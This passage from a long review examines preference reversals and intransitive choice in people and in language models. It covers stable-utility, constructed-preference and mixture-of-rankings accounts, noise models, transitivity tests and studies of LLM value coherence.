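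Even when practice removes reversals, it may not have uncovered an existing preference. A participant who keeps losing money because she overprices bets may learn a new rule for pricing them, which she could do whether or not she had a preference all along. To support the claim that practice uncovered a preference, an experimenter would need to show that different kinds of practice lead the same person to the same ranking.

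Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who worked with Tversky, objected that Plott uses rational choice to explain the answers that fit it and psychology to explain the rest. He compared this to studying optical illusions while assuming that accurate vision needs no explanation. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly in clear air. Likewise, the process that leads someone to overprice one bet may also produce her sensible price for another.

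Kahneman thought some answers were better than others. In emails to Sugden in 2015, he wrote that people often feel that one of their conflicting answers better expresses their "true self", but that in other cases they have no such feeling and are dumbfounded. Participants in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews varied in a similar way, but some changed their answers under considerable pressure, so it's hard to say how many had found a preference and how many were being agreeable.

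### One preference, two sizes of error

Another reply is that the preference is stable and the two tasks measure it with different amounts of error. Lopsided reversals don't rule this out, even though they appear to.

Suppose a man values a bet at exactly $11. We ask him to choose between the bet and $10 in cash, and separately to price the bet. His sense of its value varies around $11 in both tasks, following a normal distribution, but he is more erratic when he chooses. The standard deviation is $4 in choice and $1 in pricing. He takes the cash whenever the bet seems worth less than $10, so

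$$P(\text{takes cash}) = \Phi\left(\frac{10-11}{4}\right) \approx 0.40, \qquad P(\text{prices bet below \$10}) = \Phi\left(\frac{10-11}{1}\right) \approx 0.16.$$

If the errors are independent, he takes the cash but prices the bet above $10 about $0.40 \times 0.84 = 34\%$ of the time. He takes the bet but prices it below $10 about $0.60 \times 0.16 = 10\%$ of the time. By Lichtenstein and Slovic's method of counting, he reverses 84% of the time after choosing the cash and 16% after choosing the bet, even though his preference never changed.

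In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a general test. If a person has one stable preference and makes symmetric errors, she must favour her preferred option at least half the time in both tasks, but the two rates can differ. In a group whose members differ, many more combinations are possible. The researchers compiled 323 earlier experiments, plus 424 in which the same people both chose and gave valuations. In roughly 70–80% of these experiments, people favoured the safer option more in choices than in valuations, as the older literature would suggest. Yet under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second differed significantly from what stable preferences allow.

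This result is weaker evidence for stable preferences than it sounds, because the test allows so many combinations that it rarely rejects anything. When O'Donoghue and colleagues used the links between each person's choices and valuations, and assumed that preferences and errors were normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. But the deviations had no consistent direction. People were more cautious in choices than in valuations when comparing cash with a two-outcome lottery, but less cautious when the lottery had three outcomes. This fits poorly with the simple explanation that people who answer in money always give too much weight to the prize.

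Lichtenstein and Slovic had anticipated the noise objection with a model of their own. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which a participant truly prefers the likely-win bet, $r$ the chance that a choice misreports the true preference, and $s$ the chance that a pair of prices does. Subtracting the model's formulas for the two kinds of reversal gives

$$P(\text{predicted reversal}) - P(\text{opposite reversal}) = (1-2p)(r-s).$$

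They rejected this model because solving it for $p(1-p)$ gave values between 0.27 and 0.32, above the maximum possible value of 0.25. They then took $p = 0.5$ as the closest possible case, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, and found that they weren't. The second test is too narrow, since the formula allows one kind to be much more common than the other at other values of $p$.

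Even so, unequal error can account for the first experiment only with extreme values. Predicted reversals made up 42.5% of all responses and opposite reversals 3.1%, a gap of 39 points. If neither error rate is above one half, participants must truly have preferred the large-prize bet in about nine cases out of ten, and chosen against their own preference at least 39% of the time. Yet 65% of them never described a preference as slight. These figures could be less extreme if noise varies between people, as O'Donoghue and colleagues allow. Unequal error probably explains part of the effect but is unlikely to explain all of it. Collins and James also conclude that both random variation and the way people answer are needed to explain reversals.

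### Prices and choices in language models

Researchers have begun to compare the answers language models give when asked in different ways. Developers often use a model as a judge, asking it either to score two responses separately or to choose the better one. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a model as inconsistent when it scores one response higher but doesn't choose it in the direct comparison. This is the same kind of conflict as a preference reversal.

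Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. A model that estimates a shopper would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock should also estimate that she would be indifferent between the lamp and the clock plus $20. The researchers measured how far the answers were from the best-fitting consistent set and concluded that no single utility function could summarize them faithfully. Because the models were judging what somebody else would want, this is evidence about how they estimate value and only indirectly about any preferences of their own.

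*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* is the closest match to the original experiments. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 on 28 pairs of gambles, using three prompt formats and each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, with ten samples for every combination. In one example, a model picks the safer of two sales leads, but in a separate session puts a higher selling price on the riskier one. The models frequently reversed in the same direction as people do, and their choices and valuations often disagreed even at the highest reasoning settings.

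Models may have picked up this habit from human writing, or they may start from the prize because, as with people, their answer has to be a sum of money. Asking them to value the gambles in probabilities instead would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that starts from whatever quantity it must report should then favour the safer gamble.

Language models also make it easier to test the noise account. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that experiments on people almost never collect enough repeated answers to check one individual at a time. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times in fresh contexts. If the model chooses the safer gamble 90% of the time and prices the riskier one higher 90% of the time, symmetric noise around one stable preference can't explain the results.

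### What the question in *Utility Engineering* measures

Critics of *Utility Engineering* argued that its results also depend on how the question is asked. The prompt presents the options as observations about the world, so a model could take it to mean "Which piece of news would you rather hear?" But when the researchers speak of trading lives, they seem to mean which outcome the model would bring about if it could have only one.

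You can value two people's lives equally and still value news about them very differently. Suppose you learn that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria. Malaria is common there, so the main news is the recovery. If the person had caught malaria in the United States, you would also learn that the disease may be spreading there. Say you value a recovery at 10 units in either country and an outbreak at −1,000, and the American case raises the probability of an outbreak from 0.1% to 1%. The American news is then worth $10 - 1{,}000 \times 0.009 = 1$ unit, while the Nigerian news is worth 10. A researcher who read these numbers as the values of lives would report an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Nigerian life, even though you value both equally.

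One critic rewrote the prompts so that each option also stated what would happen to the other group. Instead of choosing between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims, the model chose between 600 Christians saved while 500 Muslims die and 500 Muslims saved while 600 Christians die. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between religions and nationalities. The critic also found that GPT-4o mini valued years of healthy life for "you" more highly when the prompt didn't include a note that "you" meant an AI assistant. This fits the suspicion that models sometimes answer such questions as a human reader would.

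Mazeika replied that the team had meant to ask about news relative to a shared background. He thought the malaria example didn't apply, because people everywhere die of terminal illness and hearing of more cases implies little about a country. The prompts also said that the patients would otherwise die, and adding those words had made little difference to the results. In his view, a choice between saving one group and saving another already implies that the model can have only one. He argued that the rewritten prompts describe different states of the world, so one would expect different utilities.

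This last answer protects the claim that models have stable utilities, but it makes the claim harder to test. A test of procedure invariance needs two questions that ought to have the same answer. It is fairly uncontroversial that bets meet this requirement, since the bet is the same whether someone chooses it or prices it. But if any change of wording counts as a change in the outcome, no rewording of the prompt could be evidence against a stable utility function. On the other hand, a model that reads the original prompt as a question about news could have stable values and beliefs. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against the exchange rates than against the finding that one scale fits the answers.

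Mazeika also agreed that models don't have a single utility function for all purposes. When models reasoned before answering, their exchange rates moved much closer to one to one, and he compared their values without and with reasoning to a person's quick reactions and considered judgements. Plott would presumably say the reasoning uncovered what the model valued all along. Someone who thinks preferences are constructed would say the model built a new answer from different considerations, such as the thought that nationality shouldn't matter.

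## The view that one chooser holds several orderings

A committee can have a preference cycle even if none of its members has one. Suppose three members rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option the committee picks, a majority would rather have another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

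A single chooser who uses each of these orderings a third of the time produces the same cycle as the committee. For each pair in the cycle, she makes the committee's choice two-thirds of the time. On this view, her choices look incoherent only because researchers have pooled choices based on several coherent rankings. Psychologists such as Regenwetter and colleagues have used such mixtures of rankings to describe human choice.

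A mixture of rankings can't produce just any set of choices. A ranking of three options can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so for any mixture

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2.$$

The chooser above reaches this limit exactly. If she made each of the three choices 80% of the time, the total would be 2.4, which no mixture of rankings could produce. A total within the limit does not prove that someone is using a mixture of rankings. A person who followed the cycle on two-thirds of occasions and the reverse cycle on the rest would produce the same rates as the Condorcet chooser without ever having transitive preferences.

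### Testing for a single ordering

Chawla and colleagues think language models probably hold several orderings because they learn from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values, and then from feedback by many annotators. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", but claim only that models behave as if it were true.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks, each with 50 items. In two tasks, which were matters of judgement, the models chose which of two jokes is funnier or which of two people a runaway car should hit. In the other two, which had correct answers, they chose which of two US cities has more people or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The models compared every pair of items repeatedly, while the researchers varied the order, wording and labels.

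To test for a single ordering, the researchers ranked the items by their average win rate. For every three items in that ranking, they measured how far the first item's win rate over the third fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires. Even a chooser with a single ordering shows some shortfalls by chance, so they simulated choosers whose probability of preferring one item to another depended only on the gap between the two items' average win rates. These simulations approximate a single ordering with the same noise for every item, most accurately when the items' underlying scores are close together.

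The models' shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. Wording and order don't explain this, because the models' shortfalls were still larger when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately. The size of the difference varied a great deal: on average, it was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically significant but negligible.

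### Fitting several orderings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each component $k$ has its own score $\theta_{ik}$ for every item, a weight $\pi_k$, and a probability $\alpha_k$ of answering at random:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

For each question, the imagined chooser draws a component according to the weights, then either flips a coin or answers according to that component's scores. The researchers allowed up to five components and summarized the weights as an effective number of components, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$. Two components with equal weights count as 2, and three with weights of 59%, 26% and 15% count as about 2.6.

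| Chooser | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
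| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

Some of these components are easy to interpret. The largest one for people corresponds to protecting children and pregnant women from the car, and Gemma 4 31B's only component is similar. People's second component corresponds to protecting doctors and executives instead. But the human data pool many people's answers, so the human components may just reflect disagreement between people.

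A mixture of five components has about 250 free parameters, compared with about 50 for a single component, so it will fit the same data better whether or not the extra orderings are real. The researchers therefore withheld a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, and its advantage was largest for the runaway car and half-lives. This is good evidence that the models' choices have structure that a single set of Bradley–Terry scores doesn't capture.

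The fit is weaker evidence that the structure consists of several value systems. DeepSeek-R1 14B has about three orderings of 50 US cities. Denver is third in two of them, which have a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the one with the largest weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and apply the idea of plural values only to questions of judgement. But the fit doesn't distinguish confusion from plural values on those questions either. In the car task, for instance, a model that was asked to name the person to sacrifice but sometimes named the person to save would seem to hold a second, reversed ordering.

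The mixture also leaves some of the incoherence unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number is 1.00, but the earlier test rejected a single ordering in all eight. The clearest example is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which has one component and an excess shortfall of nearly 8 percentage points.

### One ordering with uneven noise

Failing the test of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't rule out Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model. That model gives each option its own variance, so it can fail the test even with a single ordering. Thurstone's own model was just as flexible, since he considered several patterns of variance and correlation, according to the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012).

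For an extreme case, suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The win rates are

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.02}}\right) \approx 1.00, \qquad P(B \succ C) = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{100.01}}\right) \approx 0.54, \qquad P(A \succ C) = \Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{100.01}}\right) \approx 0.58.$$

Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C nearly always, so the choices violate it by 42 percentage points. Yet the chooser has one fixed set of mean utilities, and the violation arises only because it is very unsure about C. A language model might be similarly unsure about an isotope it has rarely read about.

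Chawla and colleagues compare their mixture with two alternatives, a single Bradley–Terry model and the same model with added coin flips. They acknowledge that the mixture can't be told apart from noise that is correlated across comparisons. They don't test a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item, which would need only about 100 parameters for 50 items. Until someone tests that model on the same withheld pairs, we don't know how much of the mixture's advantage comes from having several orderings and how much from allowing some items to be noisier than others.

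Testing for moderate stochastic transitivity could rule out uneven noise. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) shows that this condition is the only testable implication of a class of models that includes the Thurstonian ones, even if the errors of different options are correlated. The Condorcet chooser violates the condition and the chooser who is unsure about C doesn't, so violations of it would be much better evidence for several orderings than violations of the strong condition.

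There are hints both for and against this view. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If those are its true rates, no Thurstonian model can produce them. But 50 items make 19,600 triples, and the researchers picked this one as an illustration. Against the view, *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that an automated judge of short texts satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 98% of triples and the strong form in only 80%. Uneven noise would produce that pattern, although some mixtures of orderings would too.

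The two explanations also overlap. In the example with A, B and C, the utility of C is below both others 54% of the time, between them 4% of the time and above both 42% of the time. The chooser therefore behaves exactly like a mixture of the orderings ABC, ACB and CAB with those weights. Every random utility model is equivalent to such a mixture. The view that a chooser holds several orderings adds something only if there are few orderings and each one guides her answers to many different questions.

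### Ranking moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested mixtures more generally. They gave five models pairs of short scenes, each showing a violation of one of seven moral principles, and asked which was morally worse. In one scene, a driver swerves to hit a squirrel, which violates physical care. In another, a coach's wife holds a bake sale for the rival team, which violates loyalty. Each model judged six sets of scenes in two orders of presentation, producing 12 sets of 21 choices.

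The researchers didn't sample answers. They read the probability that the model's first token would be "1" or "2", with reasoning switched off, and checked these probabilities against three statistical models:

- The weak utility model requires one ranking that the chooser follows at least half the time on every pair.
- The high certainty model requires one ranking that the chooser follows at least 90% of the time on every pair.
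- The general random utility model allows any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles.

| Language model | Weak utility (sets passed of 12) | High certainty | Any mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

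No language model passed any of the three tests on all 12 sets. Still, 36 passes for weak utility is far more than random answers would produce, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 either-or answers form a ranking.

The general random utility model, tested in the last column, includes every Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry model. It also includes the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted, since a coin flip is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random. The 47 sets that failed are therefore incompatible with all of these models, at least in their exact form.

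They may be close to compatible, because the test is very strict. If a chooser prefers A to B 99% of the time and B to C 99% of the time, at least 98% of her rankings must put A above C. A rate of 90% for A over C would fail the mixture test, though most people would call such a chooser highly consistent. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 both had sets that passed the high certainty test and failed the mixture test. Counting passes doesn't separate near misses like these from serious failures.

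Passing the mixture test can also be misleading, because averaging can make choices that don't fit any mixture of rankings look as if they do. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak utility and the mixture model, with physical care ranked highest and loyalty lowest. One of the four was Gemini, which hadn't passed the mixture test on any individual set. Averaging can't cause the opposite error, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. Chawla and colleagues fitted their components to answers pooled over wordings and orders, so some of those components may reflect differences between prompts.

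### Earlier tests with gambles

An earlier study from the same group, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), reached a much more favourable conclusion. It tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles that psychologists had designed to provoke cycles in people. A typical set runs in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, so neighbouring gambles are easy to confuse but distant ones are not.

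The researchers compared weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings with an unconstrained statistical model that allows cycles. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another, and counted a failure when the data favoured the unconstrained model by more than about three to one. Weak stochastic transitivity failed in 1 of 300 tests and the mixture in 10 of 300. All 11 failures involved language models trained for chat or to follow instructions, and seven of those involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. There were no failures for the five base models, which had no such training.

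The two studies differ mainly in how much evidence they required to count a failure. Song and colleagues had 20 sampled answers per pair and required substantial evidence, while Wasson and colleagues had exact probabilities and counted any deviation. Song and colleagues also combined the two orders of presentation, so a model that always picked the first gamble would have a rate of 50% on every pair. Those rates satisfy both kinds of transitivity, since a mixture of all rankings in equal proportions also gives 50% on every pair. The absence of failures in the base models is therefore compatible with their having no preferences among the gambles.

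### Cycles without random draws

In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight models which of two films they preferred, using films from a list of 200. The study is a useful check because they set the temperature to zero, which removed most of the randomness. When they repeated a question ten times, each model gave its most common answer at least 96% of the time on average.

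Jee and Shaw fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to each language model's choices and looked for cycles among all triples of films for which the language model had compared all three pairs. Depending on the language model, 3.8% to 12.7% of triples were cycles. Coin flips would give 25%, and choosers simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry models gave 16.1–19.9%. Jee and Shaw set no threshold for passing this test, but all eight language models had fewer cycles than either comparison.

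They conclude that the models are more coherent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes. This is partly due to the temperature, since a Bradley–Terry chooser is random on close pairs and these models mostly weren't. The remaining cycles are more informative, because a model that gives the same answer every time isn't drawing a new ordering for each question, so random draws can't explain them. Position bias may account for some of the cycles, since the researchers randomized the order of the films. Others may arise because the value a model gives a film depends on which film it is compared with. Statisticians can represent this with an error term for the pair rather than for either option, which is close to saying that the model constructs its preference in response to the question.

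### Where the three views disagree

The views differ most clearly on what should happen when researchers change the wording or the task. If a chooser has a stable utility, her ranking should stay the same, apart from noise. If she constructs her preferences when asked, her ranking should change with whatever the new question brings to mind. If she holds several orderings, she should keep the same few and change only how often she uses each one.

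The two views also make different predictions about answers given close together. A model might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. It will produce a cycle one time in three if its three answers are independent, but never if it draws an ordering and keeps it for the whole conversation. The experimenter would have to rule out that the model is simply matching its earlier answers, perhaps by checking whether its choice about one pair predicts its choices about quite different people or jokes.

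Another test is to improve one option slightly. If a chooser is split evenly between two options because their utilities are nearly equal, adding a dollar to one should make the chooser favor it. If the split comes from two orderings that strongly favor different options, the dollar should make almost no difference, and the chooser will appear to have a preferential gap.

If incoherence is mostly error around one utility function, more capable models should have fewer cycles and fewer components. A model that has learned many people's values might instead keep them all as it becomes more capable, or even distinguish them better. The two Gemma models don't settle this, because the newer, larger one has fewer components than the older one for the runaway car (1.00 against 1.93) but more for jokes (3.12 against 1.00).

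The views also differ on whether a ranking from a questionnaire will predict what a model does when its choices have consequences. It should if the ranking reflects a stable utility. If the model built its answers for the questionnaire, it may build different ones in a real task. If it holds several orderings, how well the ranking predicts its choices will depend on which ordering the task evokes.

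## Whether people's choices really form cycles

Noise or switching between rankings can produce a preference cycle in someone's answers. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have argued about whether any cycles remain after allowing for both. Much of the argument concerns one small set of gambles that Amos Tversky designed to elicit cycles.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) offered students five gambles that each paid either a prize or nothing. Song and colleagues later gave similar gambles to Llama models.

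| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the odds as slices of a wheel. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24, so they looked almost equally likely to win.

Tversky expected some people to use a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser compares the odds first. If they differ by more than some threshold, she takes the gamble with the better odds, and otherwise she takes the larger prize. Suppose her threshold is 2/24. She chooses a over b and b over d, because the odds in each pair are close enough that she goes by the prize. But the odds of a and d differ by 3/24, so she chooses d over a, which completes a cycle.

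He also tried to predict who would do this. Eighteen students first chose between each pair of neighbours, and between a and e, three times per pair. Only the eight who mostly took the larger prize when comparing neighbours but the better odds when comparing a and e went on to the main experiment. They chose from each of the ten possible pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, and ended each session by playing one of their chosen gambles for money. Tversky concluded that five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. One of them chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e 75–85% of the time, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

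Regenwetter and colleagues call these participants cherry-picked. Screening was a reasonable way to test a prediction, since the main experiment used fresh choices, but it means we can't infer how common cycles are from the result of five out of eight.

The standard statistical test also gave the wrong significance levels. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and the test is inaccurate at the limits of what they allow, which is where the transitive probabilities closest to a violation lie. Iverson and Falmagne corrected for this in 1985 and found only one significant violation among the eight. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues used a more accurate correction in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) and found three.

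### Allowing rankings to change

As the Condorcet chooser shows, someone can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a condition that anyone who switches between transitive rankings must meet:

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1.$$

This triangle condition restates the limit on mixtures of rankings from the previous section. The Condorcet chooser satisfies it with equality, since $2/3 + 2/3 - 1/3 = 1$.

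Five gambles give 20 of these inequalities, and any choice rates that satisfy all 20 match some mixture of rankings. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one inequality, but Regenwetter and colleagues found only one whose violations were statistically significant. The participant described above broke six, by up to 0.15, but with 20 answers per pair that could still be chance. The researchers also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people. Four of these data sets had significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

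They then ran a new experiment on 18 students without screening them. It used three sets of five gambles: Tversky's set with prizes raised to 2007 prices, a set in which every gamble had an expected value of $8.80, and a set with non-cash prizes such as 40 film rentals or 15 sandwiches. Participants chose from each pair 20 times, with unrelated gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. In Tversky's set, 14 of the 18 met every inequality outright. One participant significantly violated the condition in both cash sets, and the other 17 had no significant violations in any set.

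A test may rarely find violations because it is too weak to detect them. To check this, the researchers simulated choosers with choice rates picked at random from outside the permitted region, and the test caught 77% of them. This suggests that the test can detect most large departures from transitivity. But randomly picked rates can be much less orderly than those of Tversky's participants, so the test may miss a larger share of the mild cycles that he predicted.

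### Separating error from preference

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was underwhelming but objected to testing for them with choice rates, which show how often a person picks A over B but not which combinations of answers she gives.

Pairwise choice rates can hide cycles. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on a third of days, has the reverse preferences on another third, and ranks A above B above C on the rest. She chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and A over C. These rates satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle condition, although her preferences are cyclic on two days out of three.

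The triangle condition can also fail for someone whose preferences contain no cycles. A person might always prefer A to B to C but mistakenly choose the less preferred option 10% of the time between A and B, 10% of the time between B and C, and 30% of the time between A and C. The left side of the condition is then $0.9 + 0.9 - 0.7 = 1.1$, which is above the limit of 1.

Birnbaum prefers a true-and-error model, which Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had applied to the kind of cycle that Tversky predicted. The model assumes that a person's preferences, which may be cyclic, stay fixed within a short session but can change between sessions. She sometimes gives the wrong answer, perhaps because she misreads the question or presses the wrong button. The experimenter asks each question twice per session, so if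 the two answers differ, one of them must be an error. With an error rate of $e$ this happens with probability

$$P(\text{answers differ}) = 2e(1-e).$$

If a person contradicts herself 18% of the time, for example, her error rate is 10%.

Repeating the questions helps distinguish cyclic preferences from errors, because preferences are more likely to repeat. Suppose the error rate is 10% for all three pairs. Someone with the fixed ranking ABC will answer A over B, B over C and C over A in $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 8.1\%$ of rounds, since this takes only one mistake. She will give that same cycle in both rounds of a session 0.7% of the time. Someone whose preferences really form the cycle will give it in both rounds 53% of the time. However, a real change of mind within a session would be treated as an error in this model.

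Birnbaum tested the model on gambles from *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (Pogrebna and Butler, 2018). Each gamble has three equally likely prizes. In one set, the first gamble pays £15, £15 or £3, the second always pays £10, and the third pays £27, £5 or £5. The first pays more than the second with probability 2/3, the second pays more than the third with probability 2/3, and the third pays more than the first with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

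Pogrebna and Butler gave 11 such sets to 100 people and asked every question twice. Birnbaum estimated from their data that 11% of preference patterns followed the predicted cycle and about 18% ran in the opposite direction. The cycles were statistically significant in four of the 11 sets. These figures could mean that everyone occasionally has cyclic preferences or that a few people often do.

In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) gave 22 people gambles of this design twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence of changing their preferences, and for 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more the further apart the sessions were. This suggests that people keep the same preferences for a while and gradually change them, whereas Regenwetter and colleagues had assumed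 that each choice is an independent draw from a fixed mixture of rankings.

### Differences that don't add up

People's choices may form cycles even if they don't follow a lexicographic semiorder. In four studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that most people combine differences that this rule would ignore. Two changes to a gamble, each too small to reverse a choice alone, could reverse it together. Very few people made choices that formed the cycle predicted by the priority heuristic, a variant of the rule.

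Tversky's 1969 paper contained a second explanation, the additive difference model. Here the chooser ignores nothing. She compares the prizes, compares the odds, and weighs one difference against the other. Ranyard and colleagues simplified this for Tversky's gambles by assuming that her net preference for the larger prize depends only on $d$, the number of steps between the two gambles:

$$P(\text{larger prize}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_0 + a_1 d)}}.$$

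For the participant described earlier, the best fit is $a_0 = 2.52$ and $a_1 = -0.98$. These two numbers reproduce her ten choice rates quite well:

| Steps apart | Net preference for the larger prize | Predicted rate | Average observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 82% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | −0.42 | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | −1.40 | 20% | 15% |

If she had a utility function, the differences between options would sum. One step is worth 1.54 to her, so two steps would be worth 3.08, and she would strongly prefer a to e. Instead, two steps are worth less to her than one, and at three or more steps her preference reverses.

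Ranyard and colleagues fitted the additive difference model to Tversky's data and four replications, with 116 participants in total. They compared it with transitive models and with a threshold model, which is in effect a noisy lexicographic semiorder. A Bayesian analysis favoured either the additive difference model or the threshold model, with a violation of weak stochastic transitivity, for 41 participants (35%). The additive difference model was clearly better for 31 of them and the threshold model for four. So most of the people with apparent cycles seem to have weighed small differences in odds, rather than ignoring them as in Tversky's preferred explanation.

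Switching between rankings can explain a violation of weak stochastic transitivity, and errors can explain a violation of the triangle condition. But the two together can't explain violations of both on the same three gambles, if errors are equally likely whichever option the person prefers. Such errors move each choice rate towards 50% without turning a minority into a majority, so they weaken a majority cycle and can't make it violate the triangle condition. For 26 of the 116 participants, the best-supported model violated both conditions, although not necessarily on the same three gambles.

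The 116 people include 26 whom two of the studies screened out and did not test further. In the three studies that tested everyone, the best model violated the triangle condition for 11 of 77 people (14%) by one statistical method and 20 of 77 (26%) by another.

Ranyard and colleagues also checked whether the violations were predictable. In four of the studies, 29 people seemed likely to violate weak stochastic transitivity, based on a pretest or a separate set of choices. The Bayesian analysis supported such a violation for 20 of them, compared with 5 of the 31 other people tested. If the violations were only chance, the earlier choices wouldn't have predicted them. But a stable habit of switching between rankings could have produced a similar result.

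### What response times add

All of these methods make some assumption about errors. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to avoid assuming any particular distribution of noise.

If the noise in a person's preferences is skewed, she may more often choose the option she likes less on average. Suppose her momentary preference for x over y is +1 on 60% of occasions and −3 on the other 40%. She chooses x more often, but her average preference is $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$, in favour of y. Response times can reveal this, because people usually decide faster when they feel more strongly, so her choices of y would be quicker than her choices of x.

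Let $V$ be the momentary strength of preference for x over y, including noise. The person chooses x when $V$ is positive, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues define her underlying preference by the average of $V$. For any distribution with an average,

$$E[V] = \int_0^\infty \left[P(V > s) - P(V < -s)\right] ds.$$

If stronger preferences always give faster answers, the choices made before a given deadline are those in which $V$ was further from zero than some amount $s$. If x choices outnumber y choices before every possible deadline, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average can't be negative either. The researcher doesn't need to know the shape of the noise or how quickly response times fall as preferences get stronger.

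The method also allows for people who switch between rankings, because the average of several utility functions is itself a utility function and can't contain a cycle. If the Condorcet chooser's utilities are evenly spaced, she prefers A to B by one step on two-thirds of occasions and B to A by two steps on the rest. She chooses B faster than she chooses A, so the method correctly yields no conclusion.

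Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with simple gambles like Tversky's. In one, 60 people chose from each pair 48 times. In the other, 30 people chose from each pair 20 times while in a brain scanner. The researchers looked at loops of three or more gambles for which the response times revealed every preference. For the average person, these preferences were cyclic in 19% of the loops in the first experiment and 14% in the second. In the second experiment, the share for individuals ranged from none to half of the loops.

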